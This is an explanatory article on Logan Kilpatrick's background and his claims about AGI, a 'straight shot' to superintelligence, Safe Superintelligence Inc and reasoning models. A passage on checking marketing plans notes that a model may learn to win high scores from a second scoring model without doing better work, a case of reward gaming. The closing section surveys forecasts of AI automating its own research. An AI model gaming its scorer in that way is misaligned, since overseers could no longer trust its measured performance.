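# Logan Kilpatrick's claims about AGI and a "straight shot" to superintelligence

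## Who Logan Kilpatrick is and what his jobs let him know

On 30 December 2024 Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, wrote on X that a "straight shot" to artificial superintelligence looked more probable by the month. Kilpatrick began as a software engineer and then moved into developer relations, helping outside programmers use a company's tools. He did that job at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from December 2022 to March 2024, and joined Google the following month. At both companies he has worked between the researchers who train models and the programmers who build on them, but has not led model research.

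Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. There is no agreed threshold, so people can disagree about whether a given model qualifies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people in all areas. A "straight shot" is an attempt to build ASI without releasing intermediate products.

Two technical terms matter for judging such a claim. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. The company pays for it before any user asks a question. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. Suppose a user asks for the smallest number that divides by 7 and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. A model that replies at once may guess wrong. If it reasons first,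 the same model can work out that the number must be one more than a multiple of 60, then try 61, 121, 181, 241 and 301 until it finds that 301 divides by 7. The pre-training is the same in both cases, so the better answer comes from the extra computation.

### NASA, Apple and the Julia language

Kilpatrick did work with NASA, though some publicity inflates the connection. The episode description for Metacast's *Ex-OpenAI Insider on AGI, DeepMind & AI* (2025) describes him as building "AI-powered lunar rovers", whereas AI Engineer's *Logan Kilpatrick*, a 2026 conference biography, says he worked on lunar-rover software and contributed to mission planning for one rover, VIPER. He also talked about interning at NASA in a long interview with freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming. His later connection with the agency concerned policy. Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside OpenAI* says he advised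 NASA on open source, software whose code anyone may read and reuse. NASA's own records support a link of that kind. NASA (2022) lists him as a speaker on a community panel for its open-science programme, and NASA (2023) lists him again, by which time he was working at OpenAI.

He was also a machine-learning engineer at Apple, where he had started as an intern. In a February 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Goes Live*, he recalled trying to track a person from one security camera's view to the next, which he called "incredibly hard" with older computer vision methods. He did not say which employer this was for, but it means he had built machine-learning systems himself before large language models came to dominate much of the field.

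Most of his public work before OpenAI was for Julia, a programming language popular in scientific computing. A NASA team introduced him to it in 2018, according to AI Engineer. Viral and Avik announced his appointment on the language's forum in *Welcome Logan as our new community manager*, and users such as Ahan_M_R (2020) were welcoming him there by 27 February 2020. He replied with plans to expand the project's teaching site, start student programmes and find partners outside the existing community. In Sustain's *Logan Kilpatrick and the Julia community* (2021), he said he wanted people to see non-technical work as a proper way to contribute to open source.

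Kilpatrick writes in his online profile that he joined the board of NumFOCUS, a non-profit that supports widely used scientific software such as NumPy and Jupyter, in August 2021. In 2022 he also worked as a senior technology advocate at PathAI, which applies machine learning to pathology, according to pretalx's *Logan Kilpatrick*, a speaker biography for that year's Julia conference. So he came to OpenAI with some engineering experience and much more experience in getting programmers to adopt new tools.

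### Joining OpenAI

In 2024, Kilpatrick told Raza Habib how he had joined OpenAI, in *What is beyond OpenAI?*. He began interviewing for a developer advocate job in June 2022. GPT-3 was already on sale to programmers, but he said almost all its customers were companies selling copywriting tools. GPT-4 had finished training, but OpenAI had not yet worked out how to release it. He started in early December 2022, on the day of the news that ChatGPT had reached one million users.

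Kilpatrick joined OpenAI after ChatGPT launched, so Metacast's description of him as "in the room when GPT launched" can't refer to ChatGPT. It could refer to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He is among the many contributors listed in the GPT-4 technical report. According to freeCodeCamp, he was the company's first developer advocate. He remembered a staff meeting in his first months at which about thirty people made up the whole effort to bring the technology to customers, from support and sales to the API.

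Kilpatrick's recollection of GPT-4 is relevant to how much to trust an insider's impressions. During his job interviews, staff told him that the unreleased model was "orders of magnitude better" than anything he had tried, but they could not show it to him. After he joined, he could use it through what he called clunky internal demos, but he still didn't see its importance. He had not tried GPT-2 or GPT-3 before applying, so he had little to compare it with. By contrast, Habib had saved hard test cases from earlier models. He ran them on a preview of GPT-4 shortly before ChatGPT came out, and it passed them all.

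Watching developers find uses for the models finally persuaded Kilpatrick. He readily granted that colleagues with more practice had understood more than he had. In late 2022 he had access to an unreleased model but lacked the experience to test it, which made the access much less useful. He had two more years of practice by the time of the 2024 post, so the episode is a poor guide to his later skill, but it does show which kind of evidence he finds convincing.

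### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in solidarity. By mid-afternoon on Monday, more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought both men back, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

Kilpatrick's job was to reassure the developers whose products ran on OpenAI's models. Posting on the company's forum as logankilpatrick, he thanked them for their support and wrote that engineers remained on call and that the company's commitment was "to our customers and our mission". He did not side with either the board or Altman. Several developers were unconvinced. One asked how OpenAI would keep operating if three quarters of its staff left, another objected to four days of uncertainty, and a third wondered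 whether he was a bot. Nobody in his position controlled the outcome, so he could hardly have promised more.

He spoke more freely a couple of months later on *Lenny's Podcast*, Lenny Rachitsky's interview programme about building products. He said that staff deeply trusted Altman and Brockman and that the news shocked them, because many hadn't known of any trouble between the board and the company's leaders. He expected a strange atmosphere when he flew to San Francisco after Thanksgiving, but found people back at work.

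He was also "glad that things happened when the stakes are a little bit lower". If OpenAI had disappeared in 2023, he reasoned, its customers would have suffered, but somebody else would have carried on towards general intelligence. The same crisis five or ten years later, under an unreformed board, could have ended much worse. He already took continued progress towards AGI for granted, whichever company made it, and expected the consequences to grow. He gave no date for AGI.

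### What he told Rachitsky about AGI and building with AI

The rest of the *Lenny's Podcast* interview is the fullest statement of his views from his OpenAI years. He said that when the company chose what to work on, it first asked whether a project would help it reach AGI. A feature that kept users engaged had to pass the same test. He described revenue as a stand-in for progress towards AGI, because money buys the computing power to train better models. One reasonable objection is that this account makes any profitable product look like a step towards AGI. He referred Rachitsky to Altman and the other leaders for details of how OpenAI measured success.

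He was restrained about the state of the technology. When Rachitsky joked that one of the colleagues on OpenAI's internal chat might secretly be an AGI, Kilpatrick answered that there were none yet. Elsewhere in the conversation, he explained why vague questions get vague answers by comparing a model to "a human level intelligence, but literally no context". This was a smaller claim than it sounds, made to support his advice to give the model more background.

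When Kilpatrick was asked how companies should prepare for GPT-5, which was then unreleased, he made fun of people who expected it to do backflips in his bedroom while writing all his code. He recalled that GPT-4 had seemed to change everything when it came out, and that people then settled into treating it as an effective tool. He expected GPT-5 to solve new kinds of problems and also become normal very quickly. He thought companies shouldn't plan on the assumption that it would "absolutely change everything". He gave this advice less than a year before the post about superintelligence.

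He did mention one reason to expect steady progress from pre-training. He told Rachitsky that GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose capabilities the company could reliably predict from the amount of computation it planned to use. He cited the published technical report, so any listener could have checked this claim. He left open whether GPT-5 would be as predictable.

Kilpatrick based his practical advice on OpenAI's plans. The company would keep improving general reasoning, coding and writing, and would probably launch a general-purpose agent, a system that carries out a task by itself and reports back. Start-ups building general assistants would therefore end up competing with OpenAI. He thought specialists were safer, and gave the example of Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. He estimated the gain for programmers on simpler tasks at 50 percent or more, but admitted he had no measurements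 of his own.

### From OpenAI to Google

Quartz reported that Kilpatrick left OpenAI in March 2024 and announced in April that he had joined Google to lead AI Studio. According to Gizmochina, the executives who had invited him included Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, one of its most senior scientists.

Kilpatrick's stated reasons for leaving OpenAI concerned its size. He told The Next Wave, a technology podcast, about the difficulty of going from a small company to a large one. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI resignations are reaching an alarming level* summarised his explanation that rapid growth had changed how OpenAI worked and left fewer chances for hands-on work with a large effect. The same article covers Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Kilpatrick made no such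 complaint, and his departure is poor evidence either way about how near he thought AGI was.

Kilpatrick's figures for OpenAI's growth were loose. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI is the New Google* quoted him recalling that the company had 100 people when he arrived and about 1,500 when he left. On *Lenny's Podcast*, only weeks before leaving, he had put the staff at 750 to 780 near the end of 2023. In the later remark, he also said Google felt like a return to a 200-person start-up, which is an odd description of so large a company unless he meant his own team.

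He told Habib that the move also took him from formal developer relations into a pure product role, though he still did much of the old job. Developers try out Gemini, Google's family of AI models, on the Google AI Studio website, and connect their own programs to it through the Gemini API. AI Studio and the API both moved into Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, sometime in the three months or so before February 2025. The post about superintelligence dates from that winter.

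He still held the job in 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, he described how Antigravity would power agents in Search, the Gemini app and AI Studio. Antigravity is Google's agent harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop for carrying out tasks.

### What a product lead sees

A product lead at an AI company usually gets to use new models before the public does, to prepare for the launch. He knows roughly what is coming and when, what it will cost to run, and which customers are unhappy. Kilpatrick showed typical knowledge of this kind in the Cognitive Revolution interview. He could explain the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash, released that day at 10 cents per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), and he knew that an image model would follow the next day. He also explained that Google cut off live video conversations after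 ten minutes because longer ones were expensive and the system struggled to keep track of what had happened earlier.

A research lead sees models earlier in their development, follows training runs in progress, knows which experiments failed, and can compare how much performance improves as the laboratory adds computation. Those results matter most for a claim about a direct route to superintelligence, but a product lead tends to get them second-hand or infer them from a nearly finished model. Neither can publish everything, and Google also has a say over what Kilpatrick posts.

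A 2024 exchange with Habib shows the difference. Habib asked whether another leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was coming, or whether the field now needed new research ideas. Kilpatrick expected models to keep improving on tests, but thought the leap would come from people building better systems around them. His example was Devin, a software-engineering agent that had impressed programmers that year even though, in his view, its underlying model was nothing special. He also admitted he was somewhat uneasy that the world had not taken a major step beyond GPT-4 in almost two years. His answer is sensible for someone who spends his days with developers, but it mostly doesn't address whether the field needed new research ideas.

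On research matters, Kilpatrick often passes on what researchers have told him. On *Lenny's Podcast*, he drew on a colleague's thread to explain that OpenAI kept its research team small because, when chips are scarce, each new researcher takes computing time from the others and can slow the whole group down. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he drew on a long conversation the day before with Jack Rae, a co-lead of Google's work on reasoning models. Gemini could accept up to two million tokens at once, enough for a large collection of documents. It did well when a question depended on a couple of facts in that material, but much worse when it had to combine a thousand. The two men suspected that reasoning, and so more test-time compute, might make such long inputs useful. Kilpatrick called this his intuition and suggested that listeners test it by running the same long input through a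 reasoning model and an ordinary one.

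## The claim that a direct path to superintelligence was becoming more probable

On 30 December 2024, Kilpatrick wrote, "Straight shot to ASI is looking more and more probable by the month", and he ended the post with "this is what Ilya saw". He meant Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who took part in removing Altman in November 2023 and left the company six months later. Kilpatrick was answering "What did Ilya see?", a running joke after the board crisis about some secret result that might have alarmed Sutskever.

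Hugh Langley's Business Insider article about the post came out the next day, according to a summary on the website Best of AI (2024). Other outlets published articles in January 2025, so people often give that month as the date of the post itself. One of these articles, Windows Central's *Google AI Studio boss says AGI will "look a lot like a product release"*, also reported Kilpatrick's longer explanation, in which he said that AGI was still coming and would probably look like a product release.

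Kilpatrick himself had more faith in releasing one model after another than in the direct route. "I'm more bullish on iterating than I am straight shot", he said. This is consistent with his claim about the direct route, because an outcome can become more probable and still be unlikely. Windows Central went further than he had, saying that he considered superintelligence achievable without much attention to intermediate products.

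### How the argument runs

Kilpatrick started from the plan of Sutskever's company. In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune that they described safe superintelligence as their mission, name and whole product roadmap. Sutskever said he would build no products before then, according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*. By "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, not the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety". The company also promised to work on safety and capabilities "in tandem", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever launches startup to develop 'safe superintelligence'* (2024).

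Kilpatrick admitted that he had thought this plan "unlikely to work", because a company that gets "the flywheel spinning on models/products" can build a "real moat", a lead that rivals find hard to overcome. When a laboratory releases a model, customers pay for it and complain about its faults. The laboratory uses the money to buy chips and the complaints to work out what to fix, so its next model is better and attracts more customers. A rival that sells nothing gets neither the money nor the complaints, and should fall further behind with each release.

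The success of test-time compute changed Kilpatrick's mind. OpenAI had recently made o1, its first reasoning model, widely available, and had announced a stronger one, o3, ten days before his post. The press was also reporting that the leading laboratories were running short of good training data, a worry Altman dismissed by saying "there's no wall". Reasoning models offered another way to improve AI while outsiders were doubting pre-training. Kilpatrick concluded that a company might reach superintelligence by continuing to scale, and he suggested that Sutskever had seen this early.

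Kilpatrick's new evidence was about technology and didn't address his objection, which was about competition. Better results from longer reasoning show that capability can grow in another way, but not that a company without customers can keep up with companies that have them. OpenAI and Google, which produced much of the evidence, were both selling their models at the time.

Laboratories train reasoning models partly on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the approaches that worked, without any customer taking part. The case for a direct path would be stronger if automatic checking worked for enough kinds of task. A laboratory could then get from it much of what other companies learn from their users, so the flywheel of product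 releases and user feedback would matter less, though the laboratory would still have to pay for chips.

### What "more probable by the month" rules out

Kilpatrick gave no probability and no date, so his words fit a rise from 2 to 4 percent as well as a rise from 40 to 80 percent. A probability that starts at 2 percent and grows by a tenth of its value every month reaches only about 6 percent after a year. Someone with those estimates could truthfully repeat the post every month that year and still think the direct route would almost certainly fail.

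He also did not specify what was becoming more probable. He may have meant that the method could work in principle for a laboratory with enough money, or that SSI would get there ahead of its larger rivals. Progress on reasoning models supports the first reading more than the second, because it also helps the rivals. Hardly anything that happened in 2025 or 2026 could have shown him to be wrong, so the post is more useful as a record of which way his opinion was moving than as a prediction.

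### His view of reasoning models in February 2025

Five weeks later, Kilpatrick explained his thinking in more detail to Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz asked why Google had stopped offering Ultra, the largest size in its first Gemini family. Kilpatrick said Ultra had been a way to prove that gains from scale would continue, and that they had. Smaller models then improved so quickly that he was fairly sure Flash-Lite, the cheapest of the new ones, was better than the original Ultra.

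He asked Labenz to imagine a new Ultra that was 5 percent better than Pro, the next size down, on every benchmark, but five times as large and expensive. He doubted that even a 10 percent gain would justify the effort when reasoning had "so much scaling" ahead of it and plenty of easy improvements left. He added that Google was still scaling pre-training, but he saw reasoning as the better use of additional effort, which fits the December post.

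But the better return on reasoning that Kilpatrick described partly reflects how a company that sells models thinks about cost. Developers will not pay five times as much for a slightly better answer. A laboratory on the direct route has no customers, so it could build an expensive model anyway if it helped the researchers make the next one.

Google's own organisation was moving away from a straight shot. Kilpatrick was pleased that his team had joined DeepMind, which now did the research, built the models and turned them into products. He expected the models and products to improve faster once the two groups worked together.

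### The case for going direct

Serving customers uses computing power, whereas a company with no users can put all of its chips into research. Kilpatrick told The Cognitive Revolution that developers kept asking to use Google's experimental models in their businesses, and that Google had to be "really picky" because serving a model at scale takes so many chips.

SSI can also concentrate on a single goal. Kilpatrick told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that "focus is the superpower of startups" and that Google could not focus on one field because it had so many products and users to look after. He was explaining how a small company serving one industry can beat a large laboratory, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a company with a single goal. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that SSI does not chase frequent product updates or try to beat competitors on leaderboards.

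The safety argument is that a laboratory with no launch date can stop when a test goes badly, whereas a company in a race has a reason to explain the result away because it would lose customers by delaying. Sutskever similarly told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that competing in the market forces difficult trade-offs on a company. But investors can also apply pressure. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that by August 2026 some of SSI's backers were pushing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

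Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, could help the direct route more than any of this. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked Kilpatrick whether good coding agents would start this cycle, he said it seemed obvious, though he joked that he might have drunk too much Kool-Aid. He had seen his own team build mobile apps at record speed. In model research the signs were still early, partly because people had to decide who could use 10,000 of Google's AI chips for a training run. If the cycle became strong, a laboratory could use its own models to learn some of what it now learns from customers.

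### What a laboratory learns from its products

Kilpatrick himself gave the best evidence against the direct route. In the same 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's Huang said that her developer friends used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex but seldom Gemini. Kilpatrick replied that it is "really hard to make a great coding model" for long-running software work without a product that does such work. He said Google made a deal with Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, because it had realized this. The people who joined from Windsurf built Antigravity, and Google's engineers began using it heavily. "You need that engine to spin", he said, and it takes time for this to improve the model.

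This is the flywheel objection, which Kilpatrick had set aside eighteen months earlier, now with coding as an example. The example matters because coding should suit the direct route unusually well. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, so a laboratory ought to be able to train a coding model without customers. Kilpatrick's account suggests that passing tests was not enough once the job lasted for hours and involved a large body of existing code. This is one manager's explanation of why his company was behind, and he had a new product to promote, but he had little to gain from admitting that Google had lacked something important.

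But much of the feedback he described came from inside Google. He said the company had more than 100,000 engineers using the models, reporting problems and taking part in live experiments. A sufficiently large company could therefore get this kind of feedback without releasing anything to the public. SSI, with about 50 employees, cannot do this on the same scale.

Outside users also find uses and faults that staff don't think of. Kilpatrick told The Cognitive Revolution that blind people were using Google's live video demonstration to get around in daily life. His team had built it to show programmers what the API could do. Users find faults by accident too, and it is better to find them in a weak model than in a very powerful one.

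Gradual release also gives the public time to adjust. Kilpatrick said in 2026 that most of Google's products were still at the "crawl" stage of using agents, because most customers were not ready for AI that acts on its own. Google had to help Search users in particular adjust. A company that released nothing until it had superintelligence would give people no chance to get used to earlier versions, and governments no chance to examine them.

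OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman have since proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This is stricter than ordinary gradual release because the limits would apply to building the system, which would rule out a straight shot even for a company that never sold anything.

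### Safe Superintelligence since the post

SSI has kept its promise not to release products, but it has not shown that this approach works. By autumn 2026 it had released no model, product or research paper, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, an analysis by the forecasting group FutureSearch. It had raised about $8 billion. Investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion in April 2025. Meta reportedly tried and failed to buy it, then hired Gross in June 2025, after which Sutskever became chief executive.

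Kilpatrick's employer has a financial interest in SSI. Google Cloud agreed in April 2025 to supply SSI with its AI chips, according to *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the company. Globes lists Google's parent, Alphabet, among SSI's investors. The chip deal came after Kilpatrick's December 2024 post but before his praise of Sutskever.

Sutskever has become less firm about the plan. He told Patel that there was still merit in going direct, but that SSI might change course if superintelligence turned out to be far off, or because it is valuable for people to see powerful AI at work in the world. He said that even a straight shot would involve gradual release. FutureSearch treats this as a softening of his position. It dates the interview to July 2026, apparently by mistake, since 机器之心 places it in November 2025. If the earlier date is right, he softened his position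 well before SSI's largest investment.

In the same interview, Sutskever also undercut Kilpatrick's argument that his direct route might work because scaling was working again. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to 机器之心's summary. He thought more data, larger models and more computation would still bring progress, but probably not another leap like those of the previous decade. He considered today's models far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He said the field was returning to research, and he was now betting on ideas it did not yet have.

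By July 2026 SSI believed its research was "worth scaling", as it announced when the chipmaker Nvidia invested in it (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI said the money would multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. Neither company disclosed the amount, but Globes and FutureSearch both put it at about $5 billion. SSI got its chips without any customers, so revenue from customers is evidently not the only way to pay for them. Sutskever's reputation made this possible, and few other founders could do the same.

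In August Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said that the company would launch its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that also backs SSI, wrote that he had access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release. Rumours spread that it could keep learning after training by changing its own internal settings as it read. After no launch came that month, FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38 percent to 8 percent. It forecasts that SSI will stick to its original plan, showing the public nothing before it reaches the level of the leading models around April 2031, years behind the companies that sell products.

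### "Ilya was right"

Kilpatrick returned to Sutskever on 12 June 2026, writing that "Ilya was right and predicted much of this". It is uncertain what he meant by "this", but he was most likely referring to the US government's move to restrict powerful models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a directive that asked Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. A similar request then led OpenAI to show GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners before its public launch on 9 July. Kilpatrick can't have meant that SSI's approach had succeeded, because SSI had released nothing.

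Sutskever had told Patel that governments would want to act once AI began to feel powerful. If Kilpatrick had this in mind, he was praising a political forecast, and his post has little bearing on whether anyone can reach superintelligence without products. The forecast is still indirectly relevant, because a company whose launch is delayed or narrowed by a government loses some of the revenue and feedback that were supposed to give it a lasting lead. A laboratory that never planned to launch avoids that loss.

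## AGI as a product, and superintelligence arriving field by field

In December 2024, Kilpatrick predicted that AGI would look like a product release, with many versions and "similar options in the market" soon afterwards. Windows Central quoted him as calling this "likely the best outcome for humanity". Four years earlier, he wrote, most people had instead expected AGI to be an "inflection point moment in history".

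He gave no reason for calling it the best outcome. Presumably he meant that if several companies sell comparable systems, no single company controls AGI and customers can leave a bad one. But competition also makes companies hurry. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Decade of May 15-22, 2025*, he told Nathan Labenz that he felt this pressure himself, because he had to weigh long-term projects against the need to avoid appearing to lag behind competitors.

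In the same interview he said that rivals launch similar products at about the same time because once one laboratory shows that an idea such as reasoning works, the others know it deserves a large investment. But he expected the laboratories to grow less alike from then on. He said they had used up the easy improvements, so advantages such as Google's infrastructure would matter more. If he was right, the first company to reach AGI could have the market to itself for longer than his 2024 post suggested.

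### What turns a model into AGI

When Labenz asked what was still missing, Kilpatrick named memory and then said AGI would be "much more of a product experience". He guessed that somebody would take a model perhaps 50 percent better at reasoning and handling long inputs, and add a memory that brings up the right facts at the right time. With good enough design, people would say the result felt like AGI. He thought training memory into the model itself was "very far out there".

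On this account, users decide when AGI has arrived. In 2024, in The Rundown AI's *Logan Kilpatrick on Google’s new Gemini Models, AI Agents, AGI, and more*, Kilpatrick favoured a different definition, based on how much economically productive work a system can do. The two standards can give different answers, since an assistant with a good memory might feel like AGI to people who use it to plan holidays and still fail at most paid work.

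*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had proposed a third approach, which judges a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. By this definition, a laboratory could have AGI for months before it released a product.

Kilpatrick's best argument for the importance of the product draws on human assistants. He told The Rundown AI that executives find it hard to make good use of an assistant, even though a person already has general intelligence. Somebody has to grant access to the calendar, set limits and explain what matters. A good assistant also asks what to do next, while most AI systems wait for an instruction. Kilpatrick thought the models of 2024 could already have done this if a developer had set them to look for useful tasks on a schedule.

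He was still making the same case in April 2026, when he said in Tessl's *Logan Kilpatrick on Who Ships AGI* (2026) that he would be very surprised if AGI turned out to be a chat window that could do anything. He expected many components working together behind a complicated interface. Coding agents are a precedent, since models could write code well before anyone built the software that made them useful on large projects.

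### Superintelligence in coding first

In the Tessl interview Kilpatrick also defined narrow superintelligence as performance beyond any person's in one field. If a system could build anything with code, he said, "humans can't compete on the same level", and he thought AI was close to that point. In June he told Sequoia Capital that it "kind of feels that way for coding right now", but that this depended on how one measured it. He expected other fields to follow before AGI, and called the result "jagged superintelligence". He suggested mathematics, finance and science, because progress comes faster where answers are easier to verify.

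The reason is that laboratories train reasoning models using automatic checking. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming problem and 4 pass the tests. A computer can find those 4 in seconds, and after the model trains on them, perhaps 10 of the next 100 will pass. The laboratory can repeat this day and night on thousands of problems.

Now suppose the model writes 100 marketing plans. Somebody has to read them all, experts will disagree about the best 4, and the sales figures may take a year to arrive. A laboratory can train a second model to predict the experts' scores, but the first model may then learn to get high scores from the second without writing better plans. Even with a perfect check, a model has no success to learn from if all 100 attempts fail.

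The fields Kilpatrick lists differ in how reliably and quickly results can be checked. Mathematics is close to programming because software can confirm every step of a formal proof. In finance, profit is easy to measure but depends partly on luck, and a strategy that fits past prices perfectly can lose money next year. Some scientific ideas can be tested in a simulation within minutes, while a drug trial takes years. So the argument is strong for mathematics and the parts of science that a computer can simulate, and weaker for the rest of his list.

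*Levels of AGI* gives a stricter test of the claim about coding. Morris and colleagues grade narrow and general systems separately, comparing their performance with people's. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. "Superhuman", the top grade, means outperforming everyone. The narrow systems they give that grade include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish.

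Coding agents had not reached that level when Kilpatrick spoke. He told Sequoia Capital in the same conversation that a coding agent alone could not yet make a good video game, partly because models were poor at drawing the moving characters. He added that nobody was about to build the next *Call of Duty* this way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code to run finished models for users. Skilled engineers do that work routinely. Kilpatrick's description fits better if he meant speed and volume, where no person can keep up with an agent.

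His ordering, with narrow superintelligence before AGI, is a safe prediction by this scale, because Stockfish was superhuman at chess long before anyone had a plausible AGI. Superhuman performance in a field as broad as programming would be new, but "narrow" probably isn't the right word for it. Kilpatrick told Sequoia Capital that the software built for coding agents had turned out to work as a general-purpose agent harness. A system that can write any program can also build itself tools for other fields, and much of AI research is writing programs.

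### "The model eats the scaffolding"

Scaffolding is another word for the software around a model, such as an agent harness. Kilpatrick's favourite way to describe its future is that each new model "eats" some of it, as he said in Cognitive Revolution's *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*, recorded in May 2026. That seems to conflict with the idea of AGI as a product, because if models keep taking over the work of the software around them, the last step to AGI ought to be a better model.

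His main example is NotebookLM, a Google product that turns a user's documents into a podcast-like conversation. He heard the story from Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app and Google Labs. At first, making a conversation took 14 steps, mostly calls to Gemini, with each step passing its result to the next. By May 2025, better models had cut this to four steps, which also made the product faster.

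Fewer steps can improve reliability as well. If each step works 98 percent of the time and any failure spoils the result, a 14-step process succeeds about 75 percent of the time and a four-step process about 92 percent. These rates are invented, but they show why a developer would gladly throw away software that took months to write. Labenz had done so at Waymark, his video company. Waymark once needed an elaborate system to interpret customers' pictures, and could now give Gemini Flash 100 images and ask which to use.

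But four steps still remained, and the product's designers had contributed a lot. Kilpatrick told Cognitive Revolution that the conversations were coherent because the team knew how to write instructions that got the best results from ordinary Gemini. Other teams could use the same model but had not made NotebookLM.

He also thinks the word "model" has changed meaning. He told Sequoia Capital that two years earlier it meant a set of weights, the numbers learned in training, that took in text and produced text. Now, he said, it means "an entire expanding, sprawling system" that includes search, a place to run code and an agent harness. So a model can "eat" scaffolding in two ways. Training can teach the weights to do a job that outside software used to do, as seems to have happened with NotebookLM. Or the company can write the software and sell it under the model's name, as with built-in search.

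If the second way dominates, most of the contradiction disappears. AGI could be a product and also carry a model's name, because the thing on sale would be both a product and a model. The main question would then be who builds the surrounding software, and the large laboratories would have the advantage. The "someone" who assembles AGI in Kilpatrick's 2025 account would probably work at one of them.

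Learning that changes a model's weights is harder to reconcile with his view. His best reply is that scaffolding often runs a couple of steps ahead of the model, which then catches up, as he told Sequoia Capital. AGI could therefore appear first in a carefully assembled product and later become an ordinary feature of models. He expected models to catch up with agent harnesses within about 12 months.

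But Kilpatrick has also proposed a test that treats generality as a property of the model. He wants a benchmark that measures how well models work in harnesses they did not train with, and said that a model that fails outside its own harness shows jagged intelligence. By that test, a product built around a model that works nowhere else would not be general, even if it felt general to its users.

Other people at Google look for generality in groups of models. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argues that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Like Kilpatrick, they think the arrangement matters, but theirs would be much larger than one company's product.

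### The case for a sharp break

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research before AGI arrives, which would make AGI nothing like a product release. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made this case in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One of them is Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in the same year as Kilpatrick.

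Lifland and colleagues start from an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress takes about seven months. They stress that speeding up progress this much takes far more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since faster employees still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

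All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several simple projections of recent trends put the arrival of the automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

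It does depend heavily on METR's estimate, as they acknowledge. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and could not settle why their previous model had gone wrong. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. That miss is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to doubt how well anyone can forecast the next step.

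If they are right, Kilpatrick's "similar options" become less likely. Suppose a lab starts six months ahead and works 1.7 times as fast, while its rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the lab leads by about 14 months of work at the old pace. The lab may also prefer to use its best system for research before selling it. But a rival with good AI would speed up too, and ideas leak between companies. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system.

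Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, where Kilpatrick works, also expects momentous change. In May 2026 he said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", the point beyond which AI progress outruns people's ability to foresee it. He still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He said all the leading laboratories were pursuing AI self-improvement, which would bring risks as well as faster research. He admitted choosing "a little bit provocative" words to get governments and economists to prepare.

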